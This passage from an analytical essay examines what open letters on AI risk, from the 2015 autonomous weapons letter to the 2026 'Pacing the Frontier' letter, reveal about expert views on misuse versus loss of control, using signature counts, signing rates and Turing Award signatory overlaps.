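The contributors had also chosen to take part in a project on AI safety. Researchers who consider loss of control a distraction would have less reason to join, so agreement may be weaker in the wider field. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey split nearly evenly over the value of working on Russell's problem, which also suggests weaker agreement.

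Some people also worked on more than one of these documents. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and served on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus. Stephen Casper, one of the lead writers of the Singapore Consensus, helped write both editions of the report, and Sören Mindermann was scientific lead for the first edition. When the documents agree, it is partly because the same people wrote or oversaw them, so they shouldn't count as three independent measures of expert opinion.

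## What can lists of signatories show?

In May 2023 hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence mentions no cause of extinction, so it covers both misuse and misalignment, like the AI Impacts question about extinction from "future AI advances". A signature therefore doesn't show whether the signatory fears misuse, losing control of AI, or both.

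The organisers were probably thinking of danger from AI systems themselves. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), director Dan Hendrycks distinguished "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" from the threat that future AI systems could pose to human existence. But the signatories endorsed only the one-sentence statement. They included professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology, some of whom may have thought first of engineered viruses or of computers controlling missiles.

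### The risks each text names

Other statements do name causes, and several name misuse and loss of control together. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories ask whether we should automate away all the jobs, "risk loss of control of our civilization", or let machines spread propaganda.

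The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, told people they could sign its open letter without believing in artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answers the question "What if I still think AGI is hype?" with "That's OK" and goes on to mention malicious actors. So one person could have signed because she expected AI to escape human control, while another who found that idea silly could have signed because he worried about scammers.

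The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asks governments to agree on limits that neither AI systems nor their users may cross. It warns of engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations, and says that "meaningful human control" will become harder to exert. Some signatories added comments. The journalist Maria Ressa wrote about engineered pandemics and "epistemic chaos", while the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that AI can "escape our control". Both count equally as signatories of the same text, so the list alone doesn't show this difference.

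The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. Its signatories want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The introduction mentions threats to civil liberties and national security as well as loss of control and extinction. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio as wanting systems that can't harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use".

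"Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of leading AI companies published in July 2026, comes closest to being only about loss of control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. They see "a real risk" that AI progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. But they also mention unspecified "emerging risks". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this ambiguity is deliberate because it lets people sign without endorsing a particular view of the dangers. One signatory, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, gave "model misuse and misalignment" as reasons.

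Statements about misuse tend to be narrower. In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". "Control" here means that a human has a say in whom a weapon attacks. The researchers feared that such weapons would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the statement, including several thousand AI and robotics researchers.

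In February 2024, more than 400 academics, artists, politicians and others signed a letter asking for criminal penalties for people who knowingly create or spread harmful deepfakes. The next month, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins signed a set of commitments, including one to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. They also wrote that the benefits of current AI for protein design far outweigh the potential for harm, so people can sign a text about misuse without being very alarmed.

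| Statement | Misuse | Loss of control | Extinction | Economic harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons, July 2015 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yes (propaganda) | Yes | Implied ("replace us") | Yes |
| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Deepfakes, February 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Protein design, March 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
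| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Possibly (civil liberties, national security) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | No | Yes | No | No |

### Who could sign, and how organisers checked

The five broader statements had very different rules about who could sign.

| Statement | Published | Signatures | Who could sign | Checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter | 22 March 2023 | 31,810 | Anyone | Weak at first, improved after false names appeared |
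| Extinction sentence | 30 May 2023 | "Hundreds" at launch | Experts and public figures | Email confirmation or personal contact |
| Red lines | 22 September 2025 | About 200 at launch, later over 300 | People "of significant standing or achievement" | Staff review and email confirmation |
| Superintelligence | 22 October 2025 | 71,390 or 134,015 | Anyone | Email verification, spam and duplicate filters, staff review |
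| Pacing the Frontier | 28 July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day, later 1,324 | Employees of frontier AI companies | None described in the letter |

The launch figures for the extinction sentence come from the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), and those for the red lines call come from eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. The later figure for "Pacing the Frontier" comes from the software developer Simon Willison.

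The superintelligence statement's website shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the organiser's list of open letters shows 134,015. The organiser may update the two pages at different times. Neither total shows how many signatories know anything about AI. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* put the number of experts and public figures at more than 1,000, but that group includes Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

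Some early names on the pause letter were false. The Future of Life Institute says that people shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and that someone maliciously added names. TIME reported that the name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefly appeared on the list. The institute now describes several checks on the signatures it publishes, but confirming that people signed doesn't show which of the listed risks worried them.

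### Why counts don't measure a gap

Suppose that *N* people agree with a statement, its organisers reach a share *r* of them, and a share *w* of those reached are willing to sign. The number of signatures is then

*S* = *N* × *r* × *w*.

Only *N* measures opinion. The pause letter has about 100 times as many signatures as the red lines call, though both cover deception, jobs and loss of control. This is probably because anyone could sign the pause letter, whereas the red lines organisers wanted prominent people.

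Open letters have no response rate as surveys do. The closest thing to one comes from Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes. On the evening "Pacing the Frontier" came out, Trask divided the number of signatures from each of three companies by that company's headcount on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Headcount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
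| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The signing rates don't show that Anthropic's staff are five times as worried about loss of control as Google's. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed, which may have made signing easier for their staff. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people. The headcounts presumably include many employees who never saw the letter, and the 90% of Anthropic staff who hadn't signed by that evening hadn't necessarily rejected it.

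Earlier in 2026, nearly 1,000 employees of two of these companies, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter about misuse, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on AI. The dispute concerned domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. "Pacing the Frontier" had about 550 signatures from the same two companies on its first evening, a little over half as many.

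That still doesn't measure the difference in support. If the organisers of the misuse letter reached twice as many sympathetic colleagues, the two statements could have equal support. The requests also differed. The misuse letter asked employers to keep existing limits during a public dispute with the military, while the other statement asked a government to help develop ways to slow down the signatories' own industry. A researcher could be very worried about losing control of AI but not trust the government to help with that.

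The signatures set a minimum for each concern, but the minimums are too low to give a useful estimate of the gap. If we use Trask's headcounts for both letters, at least 4.8% of staff at the two companies endorsed the misuse letter and at least 2.7% endorsed the letter about loss of control. The true share of staff who hold each concern could be anywhere from that minimum to 100%, so the gap could be anywhere from −95 percentage points, with loss of control ahead, to +97, with misuse ahead.

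### Reasons for not signing

Signing a letter can have consequences that answering an anonymous survey doesn't. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves the list of signatories as it stood on 28 July. Of the 1,134 people on it, 267 (24%) withheld their names. Some of them would probably not have signed if the organisers had insisted on publishing every name. One OpenAI employee who signed openly told his followers that he knew his decision "won't sit right with everyone".

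People may also share a concern but decline to sign because they dislike the text, so a missing signature doesn't necessarily show a lack of concern. The blogger thezvi explains in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) why he signed the superintelligence statement. He had declined to sign the 2023 pause letter because he considered it flawed, although he was worried about AI risk.

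Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives a fuller picture of such reasons, though from the US public rather than experts. The research group asked people whether they agreed with the statement about extinction and why, and 31.2% of the sample disagreed. Researchers sorted the explanations from those who disagreed, about 340 judging by the published percentages, into themes, and an explanation could fall under more than one.

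| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
| --- | --- |
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fears are science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

The most common objection was to how AI was ranked against other problems, especially climate change. Many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The researchers point out that "alongside" could mean that AI is just as important as those dangers, that it is in roughly the same class, or merely that governments should work on all of them. Someone who agreed with the last of these might have rejected the first.

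Most people who disagreed did not explain their answer by dismissing the danger. The themes about extinction, human control, capability, science fiction and physical form add up to 40.7%, so at least 59% gave none of these reasons. Some of these people may have thought extinction very unlikely without saying so. But even one respondent who called the risk overblown saw much more danger in governments using AI against their own people. So someone who refuses to sign the extinction sentence may still be very worried about misuse.

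Experts who declined to sign may have had quite different reasons from the public's, and in different proportions. They know more about AI, and some have employers or research funders to consider. But experts could also share the public's objections. A climate scientist might refuse to put AI in the same sentence as nuclear war, and an AI researcher might support work on misalignment but think extinction too distant to be a global priority. Finding out how common such reasons are would require asking the experts who declined.

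### People who signed more than one statement

The lists show that concern about loss of control extends beyond a handful of people. On the day "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, 867 named people had signed its warning that AI could develop beyond people's ability to control it. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). These three are building such systems, so it is hard to dismiss their concern as a misunderstanding by outsiders. The signatories may still be a small minority of their profession.

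Choosing a group in advance makes it easier to see whether the same people sign different statements. The next table covers four of the statements and lists the winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, who have a confirmed signature on at least one of them. It leaves out "Pacing the Frontier" because only company employees could sign it. A dash means no confirmed signature, which isn't the same as a refusal.

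| Turing Award winner | Pause letter | Extinction sentence | Red lines | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joseph Sifakis | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Martin Hellman | – | Yes | – | – |
| Andrew Barto | – | Yes | – | – |
| Andrew Yao | – | – | Yes | – |

Bengio signed the pause letter, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the research institute he founded. At least three of the six Turing Award winners signed both the extinction statement and the red lines call, which names misuse as well as loss of control. More than 75 people have won the award since 1966, but six out of that total isn't a meaningful share because many winners have died and others work in fields far from AI.

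The number of Turing Award winners on a list of signatories depends on when one counts. When the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction risk from AI, it named three winners who had signed: Hinton, Bengio and Hellman. The list now has at least five, partly because Barto won the award after signing.

The pattern is similar among the 50 people at the top of the Center for AI Safety's list. At least 13 of them also signed the red lines call, including ten of the 29 labelled "AI scientists", and at least five signed "Pacing the Frontier". Dawn Song, now at Meta, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed all three. But organisers tend to approach the same famous people, so this overlap is weak evidence of what the thousands of researchers nobody approached think.

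Signing the red lines call doesn't show whether someone was more worried about misuse or about loss of control, because the call mentions both. The narrower statements on misuse are more useful. Bengio and Hinton both signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons and the superintelligence statement, which demands controllable AI. Bengio also signed the 2024 letter on deepfakes. They clearly don't see misuse and loss of control as competing concerns.

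Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, also signed the weapons letter. But he has publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, and he didn't sign the extinction sentence. His position fits the claim that experts agree about misuse but are split on loss of control.

The size of the gap depends on how many experts share LeCun's view and how many worry only about loss of control. To count them, someone would have to ask the same experts to sign a separate statement on each concern and record who declined, which none of these campaigns did.
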